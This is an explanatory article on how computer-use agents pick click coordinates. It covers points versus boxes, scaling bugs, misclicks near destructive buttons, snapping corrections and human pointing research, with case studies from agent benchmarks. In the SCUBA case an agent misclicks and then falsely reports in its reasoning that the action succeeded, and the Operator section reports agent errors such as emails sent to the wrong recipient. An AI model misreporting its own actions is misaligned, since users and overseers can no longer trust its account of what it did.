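# Click points and bounding boxes in GUI grounding for computer-use agents

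## How a computer-use agent turns an instruction into a click

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software the way a person does, by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. The user describes a task in words, and a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, chooses each action based on screenshots. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer models that can do this. Most tasks require many clicks, and before each one the agent has to find the place on the screenshot that the instruction refers to. Researchers call this step GUI (graphical user interface) grounding.

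Models specify where to click in different ways. Some return a click point, a single pair of screen coordinates (x, y). Others return a bounding box, the upright rectangle around a control, and the software around the model clicks its centre. The control that the instruction asks for is the target, and a click that fails to trigger it is a misclick. Many misclicks only require a retry, but a few pixels can matter a great deal when the adjacent button deletes something.

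### From screenshot to screen

Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a loop in which the developer's program takes screenshots and carries out the actions requested by Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude replies to a task with a structured request, such as a left click at (512, 742). The program performs the click in a virtual machine or container and reports back, usually with a new screenshot. The cycle repeats until Claude answers in plain text. Claude can also request several actions at once, but the later ones are then based on a screenshot that may already be out of date.

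The image the model sees often differs in size from the real screen, so the model's coordinates must be converted before the click. The method varies by vendor. Anthropic's tool uses pixel coordinates measured from the top left corner of the screenshot. It doesn't accept a display size, so the developer's program must keep track of how the screenshot maps to the screen. For a screen of 1512 by 982 pixels, Anthropic's sample code scales the screenshot by about 0.88 to fit the model's image limits, then divides the returned coordinates by the same factor before clicking.

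OpenAI also uses screenshot pixels. It advises developers to send screenshots at their original resolution, and to map the coordinates back if they shrink them. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide, *Computer use*, set the limit for full resolution at 10.24 million pixels and reported that full resolution improves click accuracy. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now recommends instead that the model write a short script, which the developer's program runs. In the Python version, the script moves the mouse through a library called PyAutoGUI, and OpenAI's instructions to the model still call for screenshot coordinates.

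In Google's *Computer use*, the model outputs coordinates on a 1000 by 1000 grid, whatever the shape of the screen. The program computes x / 1000 × screen width and rounds down to a whole pixel, so an x of 450 on a screen 1440 pixels wide becomes 648. One grid step is 1.44 pixels wide on that screen and 3.84 on a 4K display. The grid therefore limits how precisely the model can aim, but this matters only for very small controls.

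Once the program has sent a click to a real screen position, the operating system or browser decides which control receives it. Programmers call this the hit test. Microsoft's *Mouse Input Overview* defines the mouse cursor's position as a single pixel, the hot spot, and in Windows the control that contains the hot spot responds. The area in which a control responds usually matches its visible borders, though Microsoft notes that designers may make it larger to help the user. A control's clickable region is the set of all pixels at which a click triggers it.

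In a browser, a mouse event goes to the topmost element under the pointer and, where elements are nested, to the innermost one, according to the W3C web standards draft *Mouse Events*. The containing elements can also react to it, which is why clicking the icon inside a button activates the button. If an overlay covers the button, the overlay receives the click instead. Playwright's *Auto-waiting* explains that Playwright, a library developers use to control browsers, checks in advance whether another element would receive the click at the chosen point.

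Under a hit test, a click one pixel outside the clickable region is as much a misclick as one five hundred pixels outside it, and the two differ only in what is at the point clicked.

### Points, boxes, regions and numbers

A model that outputs points writes two numbers. A model that outputs boxes writes four, for two opposite corners (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and the program clicks the midpoint ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (y₁ + y₂)/2). In a third design, the scored region, the model scores each small patch of the screenshot by how likely it is to belong to the target instead of writing coordinates, and ordinary code picks a position from the high-scoring patches. All three designs end with one pair of coordinates sent to the mouse, so the hit test doesn't use any information a box or region may carry about the control's size and shape.

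In the remaining form, the numbered element, the program first lists the controls on the screen and the model outputs an entry from that list. The program can get the list from a detector that looks for controls in the image, or from the accessibility tree, a structured description of the interface that screen readers also use. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, for example, the program might return a line for a link called "Getting started" with the tag ref_2, and Claude can click either ref_2 or a coordinate. Anthropic recommends references wherever the page has a usable accessibility tree, because a reference still works after the layout shifts. It recommends coordinates for drawings, remote desktops and other content that the tree does not describe. Anthropic's desktop tool uses only screenshots and coordinates.

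Even when an agent chooses a numbered element, that choice is often converted back into a point. When a script tells Playwright to click a named element, the library scrolls the element into view and waits until it can receive the click at a particular position. By default that position is the element's centre, according to *simulate a click at specific coordinates*, a help page from the software-testing company Autify. The same conversion happens in OSWorld, a widely used desktop environment for testing agents. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) says that OSWorld can supply a screenshot with numbered marks on the controls, but the agent still has to act through PyAutoGUI.

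Some systems skip the pointer. Anthropic's browser tool includes an action that sets the value of a form field directly, and Playwright can send a click event straight to an element. Neither action uses a screen position, so an offset can't make it miss, but the model can still pick the wrong element.

### Scoring a click and scoring a box

The usual measure of grounding is point-in-box accuracy, the share of clicks that fall inside the annotated bounding box of the target:

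accuracy = (number of clicks with x₁ ≤ x ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y ≤ y₂) / (number of test items)

Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WinDOM*, use this as their only metric and describe some of its consequences. A click in the corner of the box counts as much as one in the centre. An answer that the program cannot read as coordinates counts as a miss. If an instruction fits two controls on the screen, only the one the annotators boxed is correct.

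For a predicted box there is a second measure, intersection over union (IoU), which divides the overlap of two boxes by the area that they cover together. With P for the predicted box and T for the target's:

IoU = area(P ∩ T) / (area(P) + area(T) − area(P ∩ T))

It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. The two measures can give very different results. For example, a button 100 pixels wide and 40 high, with corners at (200, 300) and (300, 340), has an area of 4,000 square pixels.

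- One model draws a tiny box inside the button, from (240, 315) to (260, 325). The overlap is 200 and the union 4,000, which gives an IoU of 0.05. The centre of the box is (250, 320), the exact middle of the button, and the click works.
- Another model draws a box from (200, 320) to (300, 380), which covers the lower half of the button and 40 pixels below it. The overlap is 2,000 and the union 4,000 + 6,000 − 2,000 = 8,000, for an IoU of 0.25. The centre is (250, 350), and the click lands 10 pixels below the button.

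So the box with five times the IoU produces the misclick. But when the IoU is above 0.5, the centre of the predicted box always lies inside the target. If the centre were outside, at least half of the predicted box would be too, so the overlap would be at most half the predicted box's area. Since the union is at least as large as the predicted box, the IoU could not exceed 0.5. Below 0.5, IoU alone is not enough to determine whether the click will work.

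Point-in-box accuracy only approximates the hit test. It counts a click as correct even if an overlay covers the target at that point, and as wrong if the click falls just outside the box but within a larger clickable region. Li Chen and colleagues read their boxes directly from the layout of a web page, which is about as exact a source as there is, and still warn that shadows, focus outlines and transformed elements make the box differ from the region that responds to clicks.

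The same check can also guard against wrong clicks while an agent is running. A sample program from OpenAI looks up the box of the one control that the model may click and rejects any click outside it. It repeats the check immediately before clicking, in case the page has moved. This only works when the developer knows the right control beforehand, but for most tasks the model has to find it.

### How models learn to aim

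Supervised training treats the coordinates as text. Developers collect screenshots, each with an instruction and the target's known box, and write out the correct answer, typically the centre of the box. The model learns to predict that answer one token (a short piece of text, such as a digit) at a time. The less probability it gives each correct token, the larger its penalty, called the cross-entropy loss. This loss doesn't directly measure how far a click is from the right point. If the right number is 250 and the model writes it digit by digit, 251 and 259 both count as having a wrong last digit, and an off-centre click counts as an error even if it would have worked. Li Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, this way on screenshots of a Windows 11 imitation that runs in a browser. Its point-in-box accuracy rose from 70.0% to 82.1% on unseen screenshots of the same imitation,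 but fell from 52.2% to 47.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of small targets on professional screens.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and each attempt receives a score, called the reward. A rule-based reward comes from a short formula, with no human or second model as judge. In the method that Li Chen and colleagues use, the model answers the same prompt eight times, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The simplest rule gives 1 for a click inside the box and 0 for a click outside, but if all eight clicks hit, they score the same and the model learns nothing from them. Li Chen and colleagues instead use exp(−½[(Δx/σₓ)² + (Δy/σᵧ)²]), plus a small bonus for a readable answer. Here Δx and Δy are the click's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of the box, and σₓ and σᵧ are half the box's width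 and half its height. They describe this as a point-in-box check, but the formula gives 0.61 at the middle of an edge and 0.37 at a corner, so a click just outside an edge can score higher than one just inside a corner. Training with this reward still helped. The untrained model averaged 60.9% on three benchmarks of real screenshots, and full supervised training left it at 60.8%, while a brief supervised phase followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 64.3%.

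### Where misclicks come from

A misclick can happen because the model chooses the wrong control, because it chooses the right one but places the click badly, or because the program mishandles correct coordinates. As an example of the third cause, suppose a screen is 1920 pixels wide and the program gives the model a screenshot scaled down to 1280. A target at x = 900 on the screen appears at x = 600 in the screenshot, and the model correctly outputs 600. The program should multiply that by 1.5. If it sends 600 unconverted, the click lands 300 pixels left of the target.

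The error grows with distance from the top left corner. The same bug misses a target at x = 90 by only 30 pixels, so the click might still land on a wide button, but it misses a target at x = 1800 by 600. On a Mac with a high-density display, the error can go in the opposite direction. The screenshot may have twice as many pixels along each side as the coordinate system for clicks, so unconverted clicks land too far right and too low. Mixing up the vendors' conventions causes similar errors. For the target at x = 900, Google's grid gives 469 regardless of the size of the screenshot, and a program that treats this as pixels misses by 431.

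Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) identifies this kind of mismatch as the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. In the tool version those guidelines cover, Anthropic's servers shrank oversized screenshots without notice, so a developer could get the click coordinates wrong without knowing that they needed scaling. The newer toolset rejects oversized screenshots with an error instead of resizing them, but the developer still has to scale the coordinates back.

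Placement errors depend mostly on the size of the target. Anthropic gives the example of a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K display, which shrinks to about 5 pixels when the screenshot is reduced to 1280 by 720. If the model aims at the middle and is off by three pixels in the image, the click is nine pixels off on the screen and misses the box. Anthropic's main remedy is a zoom action that lets Claude request part of the screen at full resolution. Claude must still give its answer in the coordinates of the whole screenshot, so zooming adds a small coordinate conversion.

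Clicking more precisely does not help when the model has chosen the wrong control. Anthropic attributes these errors to ambiguous instructions and to similar-looking elements near the target, and suggests prompts that state a position, such as "the blue Submit button in the bottom right." The model seldom gives warning. Li Chen and colleagues point out that grounding errors show up as clicks on unintended elements rather than refusals. Choosing a control and clicking it precisely may be partly separate skills. In internal tests, Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.6 more precise at clicking and Claude Opus 4.6 stronger at reasoning, though it gave no figures.

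The pattern of misses helps identify their cause. Anthropic's troubleshooting table attributes a consistent offset in one direction to scaling. It attributes clicks that land in the right area but miss the target to small target size or lost detail. This doesn't work on a crowded toolbar, where a click that lands four pixels off, on the next icon, looks the same as a deliberate choice of that icon. Point-in-box accuracy can't distinguish the two either, because it records both as a miss. Benchmarks usually don't detect conversion bugs in a deployed agent, because the benchmark's own code does the scaling.

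## A Delete button next to Cancel: when a small offset does damage

Cancel and Delete often sit side by side, and a click meant for one can trigger the other. *AppCopilot* (Fan, Dang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an agent that operates Android phones, uses this pair to argue against agents that aim at single points. The argument is part of a longer account of why phone agents fail.

A control responds to clicks anywhere within a region, but developers usually train the model to output one pair of coordinates. If the training data records a single spot for each control, such as its centre, the model learns that spot and not the rest of the area that would also work. Fan and colleagues expect this to cause two kinds of failure. When a button moves slightly on another device, or something partly covers it, a learned coordinate can miss even though the model recognised the right control.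 And on any layout, an error of a few pixels can put the click outside the control. In a dense interface, the neighbouring control may do the opposite of what the user asked.

They give no measurements for either claim. The second claim also depends on the size of the controls, the gap between them and the typical error, none of which they report. A click a few pixels from the middle of an ordinary Cancel button still lands well inside it.

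### How far a click has to stray

Some simple geometry shows when the worry is justified. The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements of any model. Suppose that a model aims at the centre of the target, and that its horizontal and vertical errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 8 pixels. About 68% of clicks then land within 8 pixels of the aim in each direction, and about 95% within 16. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For a target of width w and height h:

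P(hit) = [2Φ(w/2σ) − 1] × [2Φ(h/2σ) − 1]

A neighbour of the same size, to the right across a gap g, begins w/2 + g pixels from the aim and ends w pixels further on:

P(neighbour) = [Φ((3w/2 + g)/σ) − Φ((w/2 + g)/σ)] × [2Φ(h/2σ) − 1]

Two dialog buttons, each 80 by 32 pixels, sit side by side, 8 pixels apart. An agent aims at the centre of one, and its clicks have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 8 pixels on each axis. The button's left and right edges are five standard deviations from the centre, and its top and bottom edges are two, so about 95% of clicks hit it (1.000 × 0.954). Nearly all the misses land above or below the button. The other button starts 48 pixels from the aim point, or six standard deviations, so a click reaches it about once in a billion attempts.

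If two toolbar icons are 16 pixels square and 4 pixels apart, every edge of the target is 8 pixels, or one standard deviation, from the aim point. The hit rate is then 0.683 × 0.683, or 46.6%. The neighbour runs from 12 to 28 pixels to the right of the aim point, which is 1.5 to 3.5 standard deviations. The probability that the click lands on it is 0.0666 × 0.683, or 4.5%.

A small offset can do damage when icons are small and crowded, such as the edit, copy and delete symbols in each table row. It hardly matters for Cancel and Delete buttons of ordinary dialog size, unless the predicted click point is already far from the button's centre.

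Aiming at the centre of a button leaves the most margin for error. Fan and colleagues nonetheless treat centre-only training data as a flaw, and they collected human demonstrations for AppCopilot partly because people tap anywhere within a control. If a model with the same 8-pixel error spread its aim evenly over the whole 80 by 32 button, it would hit only 74% of the time. It would land on the neighbouring button about once in 150 clicks, compared with once in a billion when aiming at the centre. A model needs to know about the rest of the button when an overlay covers the centre, but copying the spread of human taps on an uncovered button only reduces the margin for error.

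Real errors may not be normally distributed, and rare large ones would make a misclick on a big button's neighbour more likely than calculated here. A scaling bug can also produce a constant offset. If it shifts every click 20 pixels to the right, an agent that aims perfectly at one icon hits the middle of the next. The calculation also leaves out cases where the agent chooses the wrong control, which can make it click Delete wherever that button is on the screen.

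### The expected cost of a click

Point-in-box accuracy counts every miss the same, but their consequences differ. Baymard Institute, which researches the usability of websites, warns that accidental clicks on "Delete", "Send" or "Pay" can be very costly. Suppose that a hit costs nothing, that a harmless miss costs 1 (another screenshot and another try) and that the neighbouring icon is destructive and costs 100:

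expected cost = 1 × P(harmless miss) + 100 × P(neighbour)

When the agent aims at the centre of the 16-pixel icon, 46.6% of clicks hit it, 4.5% land on the neighbour, and the remaining 48.9% are harmless misses. The expected loss is about 5.0, with 0.49 from harmless misses and 4.54 from clicks on the neighbour. Fewer than one in ten misses land on the neighbour, but they account for nine-tenths of the expected loss.

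Now move the aim 2 pixels to the left, away from the destructive icon. The target then extends 6 pixels to the left of the aim and 10 to the right:

- The horizontal chance of a hit is Φ(1.25) − Φ(−0.75) = 0.8944 − 0.2266 ≈ 0.668. Multiplied by the vertical 0.683, that gives a hit rate of 45.6%.
- The neighbour now runs from 14 to 30 pixels away, so its horizontal share is Φ(3.75) − Φ(1.75) = 0.9999 − 0.9599 = 0.040. Multiplied by 0.683, that gives 2.7%.
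- The remaining 51.7% are harmless misses, and the expected cost is 0.52 + 2.73, or about 3.2.

The agent gives up one percentage point of accuracy and cuts the expected cost by more than a third. The trade is this good because the hit rate peaks at the centre, so a small shift barely changes it, while the chance of reaching the neighbour falls steeply from the first pixel. Larger shifts cost more accuracy:

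| Aim, pixels left of centre | Hits the target | Hits the neighbour | Expected cost per click | Expected cost per successful click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6% | 4.5% | 5.0 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 45.6% | 2.7% | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 42.6% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 38.1% | 0.8% | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 32.6% | 0.4% | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 20.6% | 0.1% | 0.9 | 4.3 |

Cost per click is still falling at 12 pixels, where the aim is off the icon altogether, because a deliberate miss has a cost of only 1. Minimising this measure alone would therefore favour missing on purpose. Since the agent has to hit the icon eventually, the last column divides the cost per click by the hit rate, which gives the expected total cost if the agent keeps trying until it succeeds. By that measure, the best aim is close to the icon's left edge. This assumes that the error on each attempt is independent, which favours the agent,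 since a model that sees the same screenshot again may well repeat its mistake.

The best point to aim for also depends on what is on the other side of the target. If a second destructive icon sits 4 pixels to the left of the target, the expected penalty per click is 9.5 at the centre and 10.3 with the 2-pixel shift.

### Moving a stray click to the nearest control

AppCopilot does use the extent of controls, but to correct clicks after the model has chosen them. OmniParser, an open-source tool from Microsoft, first finds the controls on the screenshot. It combines an object detector, which draws the boxes, with text recognition and a model that describes what each control probably does. The program then checks the model's click point (x, y) against the boxes. If the point is inside any box, the program keeps it. If not, the program calculates the distance to each box, with corners (x₁, y₁)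 and (x₂, y₂), as

d = √(max(x₁ − x, 0, x − x₂)² + max(y₁ − y, 0, y − y₂)²)

and moves the click to the centre of the nearest one. Fan and colleagues reason that a user nearly always means to press some control, so a click on empty background must be an error.

Moving a click to the centre of the nearest control helps when the click falls just outside a lone button, but it can cause harm when a destructive control is nearby. Suppose Cancel runs from x = 100 to x = 180 and Delete from x = 188 to x = 268, and the agent means to press Cancel. A click at x = 183 is 3 pixels from Cancel and 5 from Delete, so it moves to the centre of Cancel. A click at x = 185 would have landed harmlessly in the gap, but it is closer to Delete and moves to the centre of Delete. A click at x = 190 is already on Delete, so the method does not correct it.

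The correction has a large effect on the two 16-pixel icons. If they are the only controls on the screen and the detector finds both perfectly, every click goes to one of them, divided at the middle of the gap, 10 pixels from the target's centre. The hit rate rises from 46.6% to Φ(1.25), or 89.4%, but the share of clicks that trigger the neighbour also rises, from 4.5% to 10.6%. The expected loss per click more than doubles, from 5.0 to 10.6. Per successful click, it rises only from 10.8 to 11.8, because the agent needs fewer attempts. If the neighbour is harmless, the correction is clearly worthwhile, because the expected loss per click falls from 0.53 to 0.11.

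The correction uses only the geometry of the boxes. Fan and colleagues note that a plain object detector may label Save, Cancel and Delete all as "Button", and they chose OmniParser because it also describes what each control does. But their rule for moving the click doesn't compare those descriptions with the instruction, so it can't favor Cancel when the user asked for Cancel.

A second rule stops the agent from repeating a useless correction. The program stores a fingerprint of each screen along with any corrected clicks that changed nothing there. If the same correction comes up again on that screen, the program sends the model's original click instead. This can free an agent that is stuck on an unresponsive control. The rule doesn't prevent repeated clicks on Delete, because a deletion changes the screen and the program therefore treats the click as having worked.

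AppCopilot also runs several agents in parallel and has them vote. For a click, the program averages the proposed positions and picks the proposal nearest to the average. This can reduce random scatter, but it doesn't remove an offset that all the agents share.

Fan and colleagues report how often the whole system predicts the next action correctly on benchmarks of phone tasks, but not how their method affects misclicks. On CAGUI, a Chinese benchmark, the system matches the reference action exactly in 90.9% of steps, against 91.3% for AgentCPM-GUI, the model it builds on. They don't compare results with and without the correction, or record what the wrong clicks landed on. The rest of the evaluation consists of demonstrations of the agent completing tasks such as topping up a phone or sending a message.

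### What a box adds to a point

In the icon example, moving the aim 2 pixels to the left requires information about where the target ends, where the neighbour begins and whether the neighbour is destructive. A click point provides none of this, and a box around the target provides only the target's edges. The rest has to come from a detector, the accessibility tree or a model that also outputs the surrounding controls. A model trained on box centres learns to aim at the centre whatever lies next to the target.

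A box is also only as good as its position. If the model draws a box of exactly the right size 20 pixels too far to the right, its centre is the centre of the neighbouring icon. Boxes do offer one possible statistical advantage, since the click is the average of two estimated edges in each direction. If each edge has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of opposite edges have correlation ρ, the midpoint has standard deviation

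σ × √((1 + ρ)/2)

If the errors in the two edges are independent (ρ = 0), averaging them reduces the standard deviation from 8 pixels to 5.7. The hit rate on the 16-pixel icon would rise from 46.6% to 71%, and the share of clicks landing on the neighbour would fall from 4.5% to 1.4%. But if the model has misjudged where the icon is, both edges shift together, ρ is close to 1, and the average is no more accurate than a single predicted point.

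### How people aim at small and risky targets

Human pointing has the same problem, and psychologists have studied it since the 1950s. Fitts's law, which Paul Fitts published in 1954, predicts how long a person takes to move to a target from its distance D and width W. In a common modern form:

time = a + b log₂(D/W + 1)

The constants a and b depend on the person and the device. For a target 600 pixels away, the logarithm is 3.1 for an 80-pixel button and 5.3 for a 16-pixel icon, so people slow down for the icon. Models have no built-in adjustment like this, since writing an icon's coordinates takes about as many tokens as writing a button's. The closest equivalent is an extra look at the screen, such as Anthropic's zoom action. Researchers who use the law often work with an effective width of about 4.13 standard deviations, which covers 96% of movements. For the 8-pixel error in the illustration,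 that is 33 pixels.

Fitts's law treats all misses alike, but an experiment by Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy added a penalty for some of them, which makes it a close human counterpart to the Delete button example. As Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013) describe it in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*, people reached quickly to a touch screen that showed a green circle and a red circle, both about 9 millimetres in radius. Touching green earned 100 points, and touching red lost 100 or 500, depending on the condition. The best aim point was off the green circle's centre, on the side away from the red one. People shifted their aim as the payoffs changed, and they won between 92.0% and 106.9% of the predicted optimum. *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood* reports a similar result for adults, who aimed further from the target's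 centre when the penalty was larger or the penalty circle was closer. On average, they shifted by almost exactly the distance that would maximise their points.

A person can aim well in this way without knowing their own errors precisely. Zhang and colleagues calculated that someone who wrongly believed their touches were spread evenly over a disc would still earn 97% of the maximum. They then asked 18 people which of two shapes would be easier to hit. Everyone's real errors were larger vertically than horizontally, by a median factor of 1.44, but almost nobody took this into account, and eight people chose as if only the area of the shapes mattered. So an agent could probably get much of the benefit from a rough estimate of its own scatter. The people in these experiments, however, could always see both circles clearly and knew what each was worth.

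### Interfaces that allow for bad aim

Designers can also make the neighbour harder to hit. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.8* explains a web accessibility rule that targets should measure at least 24 by 24 CSS pixels, a unit that doesn't depend on the display's density. The stated purpose is to help people, including those with hand tremors, use a control without accidentally activating the one beside it. A smaller target can still pass if a circle 24 CSS pixels across, centred on it, doesn't overlap another target or the same circle around another undersized target.

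The 16-pixel icons in the illustration fail, because their centres are only 20 pixels apart. Widening the gap from 4 pixels to 8 would be enough. But passing the test does not ensure safety from an agent with an 8-pixel error, as the same formulas show if one CSS pixel equals one screenshot pixel:

| Layout | Meets the W3C minimum | Hits the target | Hits the right-hand neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
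| 16-pixel icons, 4 apart | No | 46.6% | 4.5% |
| 16-pixel icons, 8 apart | Yes | 46.6% | 1.6% |
| 20-pixel icons, 4 apart | Yes | 62.2% | 3.2% |
| 24-pixel icons, touching | Yes | 75.1% | 5.8% |
| 80 by 32 buttons, 8 apart | Yes | 95.4% | Almost never |

Icons that are 24 pixels wide and touch each other pass, yet the agent clicks the neighbour more often than it does with the smaller icons that fail. Larger icons raise the hit rate, but protection against hitting the neighbour comes from the distance between the aim point and the neighbour's edge, which is 12 pixels in both layouts. Shrinking the screenshot makes the problem worse. On a 4K display with two screen pixels to each CSS pixel, an icon 24 CSS pixels wide is only 16 pixels wide in a 1280 by 720 screenshot.

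W3C adds that touchscreen devices generally detect which control is closest to a finger, which is one reason spacing can help as much as size. An agent's simulated mouse click isn't corrected this way unless the developer adds a correction like AppCopilot's. The rule also sets the same minimum for Delete as for any other control, and it exempts some targets, such as links within sentences and pins on a map, so even a fully compliant page can contain tiny, crowded targets.

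Coding Horror's *The Opposite of Fitts' Law* compares destructive controls to the lever of an ejector seat, which nobody should be able to pull by accident while reaching for the cabin lights. Its example is an old version of Gmail that put Send right beside Save Now. Microsoft's *Confirmations*, a guideline from the Windows 7 era, recommends placing destructive commands away from others and requiring several actions to complete them. In the icon example, moving the destructive icon from 4 to 24 pixels away would cut the chance of a stray click on it to about one in 46,000, even with the aim at the centre.

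Confirmation dialogs are the best-known safeguard, but Microsoft recommends them only for actions that have significant consequences or are hard to undo. People who see too many dismiss them without reading, and a dialog should be removed if users give the same answer about 98% of the time. An agent with poor aim might make such a dialog worth keeping. If users ask for the destructive icon and its neighbour equally often, the destructive icon gets 4.5 accidental clicks for every 46.6 intended ones, so about 9% of the clicks on it are mistakes.

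A dialog also gives the agent a bigger target. In a guideline for iPhone alerts, Apple tells developers to give destructive buttons a special style and to include a Cancel button. This again puts Delete next to Cancel, as in the AppCopilot argument, but if the buttons are as large as those in the first example, an 8-pixel error is very unlikely to hit the wrong one. The risk is then that the model misinterprets the dialog as the next step of the task, rather than the result of a misclick, and confirms. An agent that sends several actions at once might even click through the dialog before seeing it.

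Undo lets users reverse a mistaken click after it takes effect. *Destructive actions*, from Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, reserves confirmation for actions that can't be reversed. For reversible changes that take effect immediately, such as moving a post to the trash, it recommends a brief message with an Undo option wherever possible. Microsoft cautions that undo is not enough if users don't realise they have made a mistake, so the interface should make bad outcomes obvious. An agent can use undo only if the damage is visible in the next screenshot and the model notices it before the option disappears. A completed payment may have no undo option. Fan and colleagues trained AppCopilot to stop at the payment page and leave the final confirmation to the user, but this doesn't help if an earlier misclick has already pressed Pay.

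## Misclicks in running agents and their consequences

Most misclicks that researchers have described in running agents waste time but do no lasting damage. A stray click opens the wrong panel or does nothing, and the agent then corrects it, repeats it or carries on without noticing.

Early evidence of misclicks came from *OSWorld* (2024), which introduced a desktop environment for testing agents on 369 tasks in programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the image editor GIMP. The strongest models of the time completed fewer than 6% of the tasks from screenshots alone. Inaccurate mouse clicks were the most common error, appearing in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failed runs. The comments in the model's code often described the right step, but the coordinates were wrong.

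Some agents kept missing and adjusting their clicks until they ran out of steps. Others clicked something unintended, which brought up a pop-up or opened an unrelated program, and could not return to the task. The 75% of failed runs that contained a misclick may include some that failed for another reason.

### The favourite icon

*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts agent failures into 36 types, including the misclick. In its example, an agent doing a shopping task in Chrome had to click the image of a product category, but it hit a nearby "favorite" icon and could not recover.

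The case comes from *OSWorld*, where the shop is Nike's online store. A coordinate error made the agent click the favourite button, and it failed to navigate back. Zhou and colleagues added that the button was near the target, which the original caption doesn't say, so the case is weaker evidence about neighbouring controls than their version suggests.

Marking a product as a favourite is easy to reverse, so the click itself did the user no harm. The task failed because the agent didn't recover. *OSWorld* reports no harmful or damaging behaviour in any of its experiments, but its scoring scripts mainly checked whether the agent had completed the task and did little to check for unnecessary damage. An agent that deleted an unrelated file could still have scored full marks.

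### Nineteen data grids and a missed Add button

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MatToolBench*, tested seven models on software for materials scientists, with a limit of 50 steps per task. The best model completed 25% of the tasks in graphical programs. Wu and colleagues then inspected runs by one model, ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1-8. About 30% of the inspected runs in graphical programs contained at least one grounding error. The agent corrected itself in half of those and never recovered in the other half, roughly 15% of the inspected runs. Wu and colleagues don't say how many runs they inspected.

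One example comes from Avantage, a program for analysing X-ray spectra. The agent had to arrange two spectra in a comparison view. At step 20 it had loaded one and was viewing it in a window called Data Grid 14. The toolbars contain several similar icons, and each click on the wrong one opened another data grid. By step 40 there were 19 data grids. The agent never selected both spectra or found the right layout, and it used up its remaining steps.

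Wu and colleagues describe such errors as valid plans with badly placed coordinates. But with icons this similar, the model may instead have chosen the wrong one. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) is stricter and counts a grounding error only when the model names the correct target in its written reasoning but its action misses that target.

A misclick that changes nothing can also go unnoticed. *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) ran agents on 300 tasks in Salesforce, a platform businesses use to manage customer records. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 was setting up a queue and had to move the entry "Case" from a list of available objects to a list of selected ones by clicking an arrow button labelled "Add". The model clicked at (378, 693), on the word "Add" instead of the button, so nothing moved. At the next step it falsely stated in its reasoning that the selected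 list no longer showed "-None-", and it went on to add a member to the queue.

Dai and colleagues attribute the false report to the agent's input, which contained a history of its earlier actions but only the latest screenshot. The history included the click but didn't show that it had failed. Another agent, Agent-S2.5, missed the same button, but it has a reflection step that checks whether the previous action worked. In that step, it found that the list still showed "-None-", so it tried again and completed the task.

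Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right button when it could pick from numbered elements. To make this possible, Dai and colleagues first had to modify the standard detector, which didn't find the button.

Agents still misclick. *OS-Omni* (2026) lists clicking a neighbouring button or the wrong cell among the typical failures of screenshot-only agents, especially in dense office files, diagrams and mobile settings.

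### How errors accumulate

A long task gives even a small error rate many chances to matter. If each click misses with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one misclick in n clicks is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1% per click, 40 clicks give 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%.

| Misclicks per click | 10 clicks | 40 clicks | 100 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
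| 1% | 9.6% | 33.1% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 87.1% | 99.4% |

To keep the chance of any misclick in a 40-click task down to 1%, the agent could miss only about once in 4,000 clicks.

A grounding error rate near 1% per step is realistic for difficult software. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, Doubao averaged 39 steps per task in graphical programs. If 30% of those runs contained a grounding error and the errors were independent, the rate was about 0.9%. This is a rough estimate, partly because some steps are keystrokes or waits.

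Real errors also cluster. The agent in Avantage opened one data grid after another, and in a different program the same model alternated between two adjacent entries in a file dialog until it ran out of steps. When errors cluster, the same number of misclicks fall in fewer runs, so more runs are free of errors than the formula predicts, but each affected run has more misclicks on average.

Recovery lowers the risk of failing the task. If an agent misclicks on 1% of its clicks and repairs half of those misclicks, the chance of an unrepaired one in 40 clicks falls from 33% to 18%. Recovery can't undo permanent damage, however. If one misclick in a hundred hits a destructive control, a 40-click task has a 0.4% chance of such a hit, or about one task in 250, however well the agent recovers from ordinary errors. These rare hits can still account for most of the expected harm.

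### Thirteen errors in OpenAI's test of Operator

Before releasing Operator, a browser agent, in January 2025, OpenAI tested the model without its safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected uses, such as purchases and email management. The *Operator System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could easily reverse 8 of them within a few minutes. The other 5 were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe.

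OpenAI attributes none of these errors to click position. It describes the outcomes of the five serious ones but not their causes, and each could have come from either a misclick or a misjudgement. The possible causes below are illustrations:

| What happened | A misclick that could cause it | A misjudgement that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Email sent to the wrong recipient | Clicking the next name in a list of suggestions | Confusing two people |
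| Email labels wrongly removed in bulk (two cases) | Hitting the wrong toolbar icon | Misunderstanding which emails the user meant |
| Medication reminder set for the wrong date | Clicking the next day in a calendar | Misreading the date |
| Wrong item ordered for food delivery | Pressing the button of the next dish | Misreading the menu |

The sample is also small. If the five serious errors came from five different tasks, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 2% to 11%.

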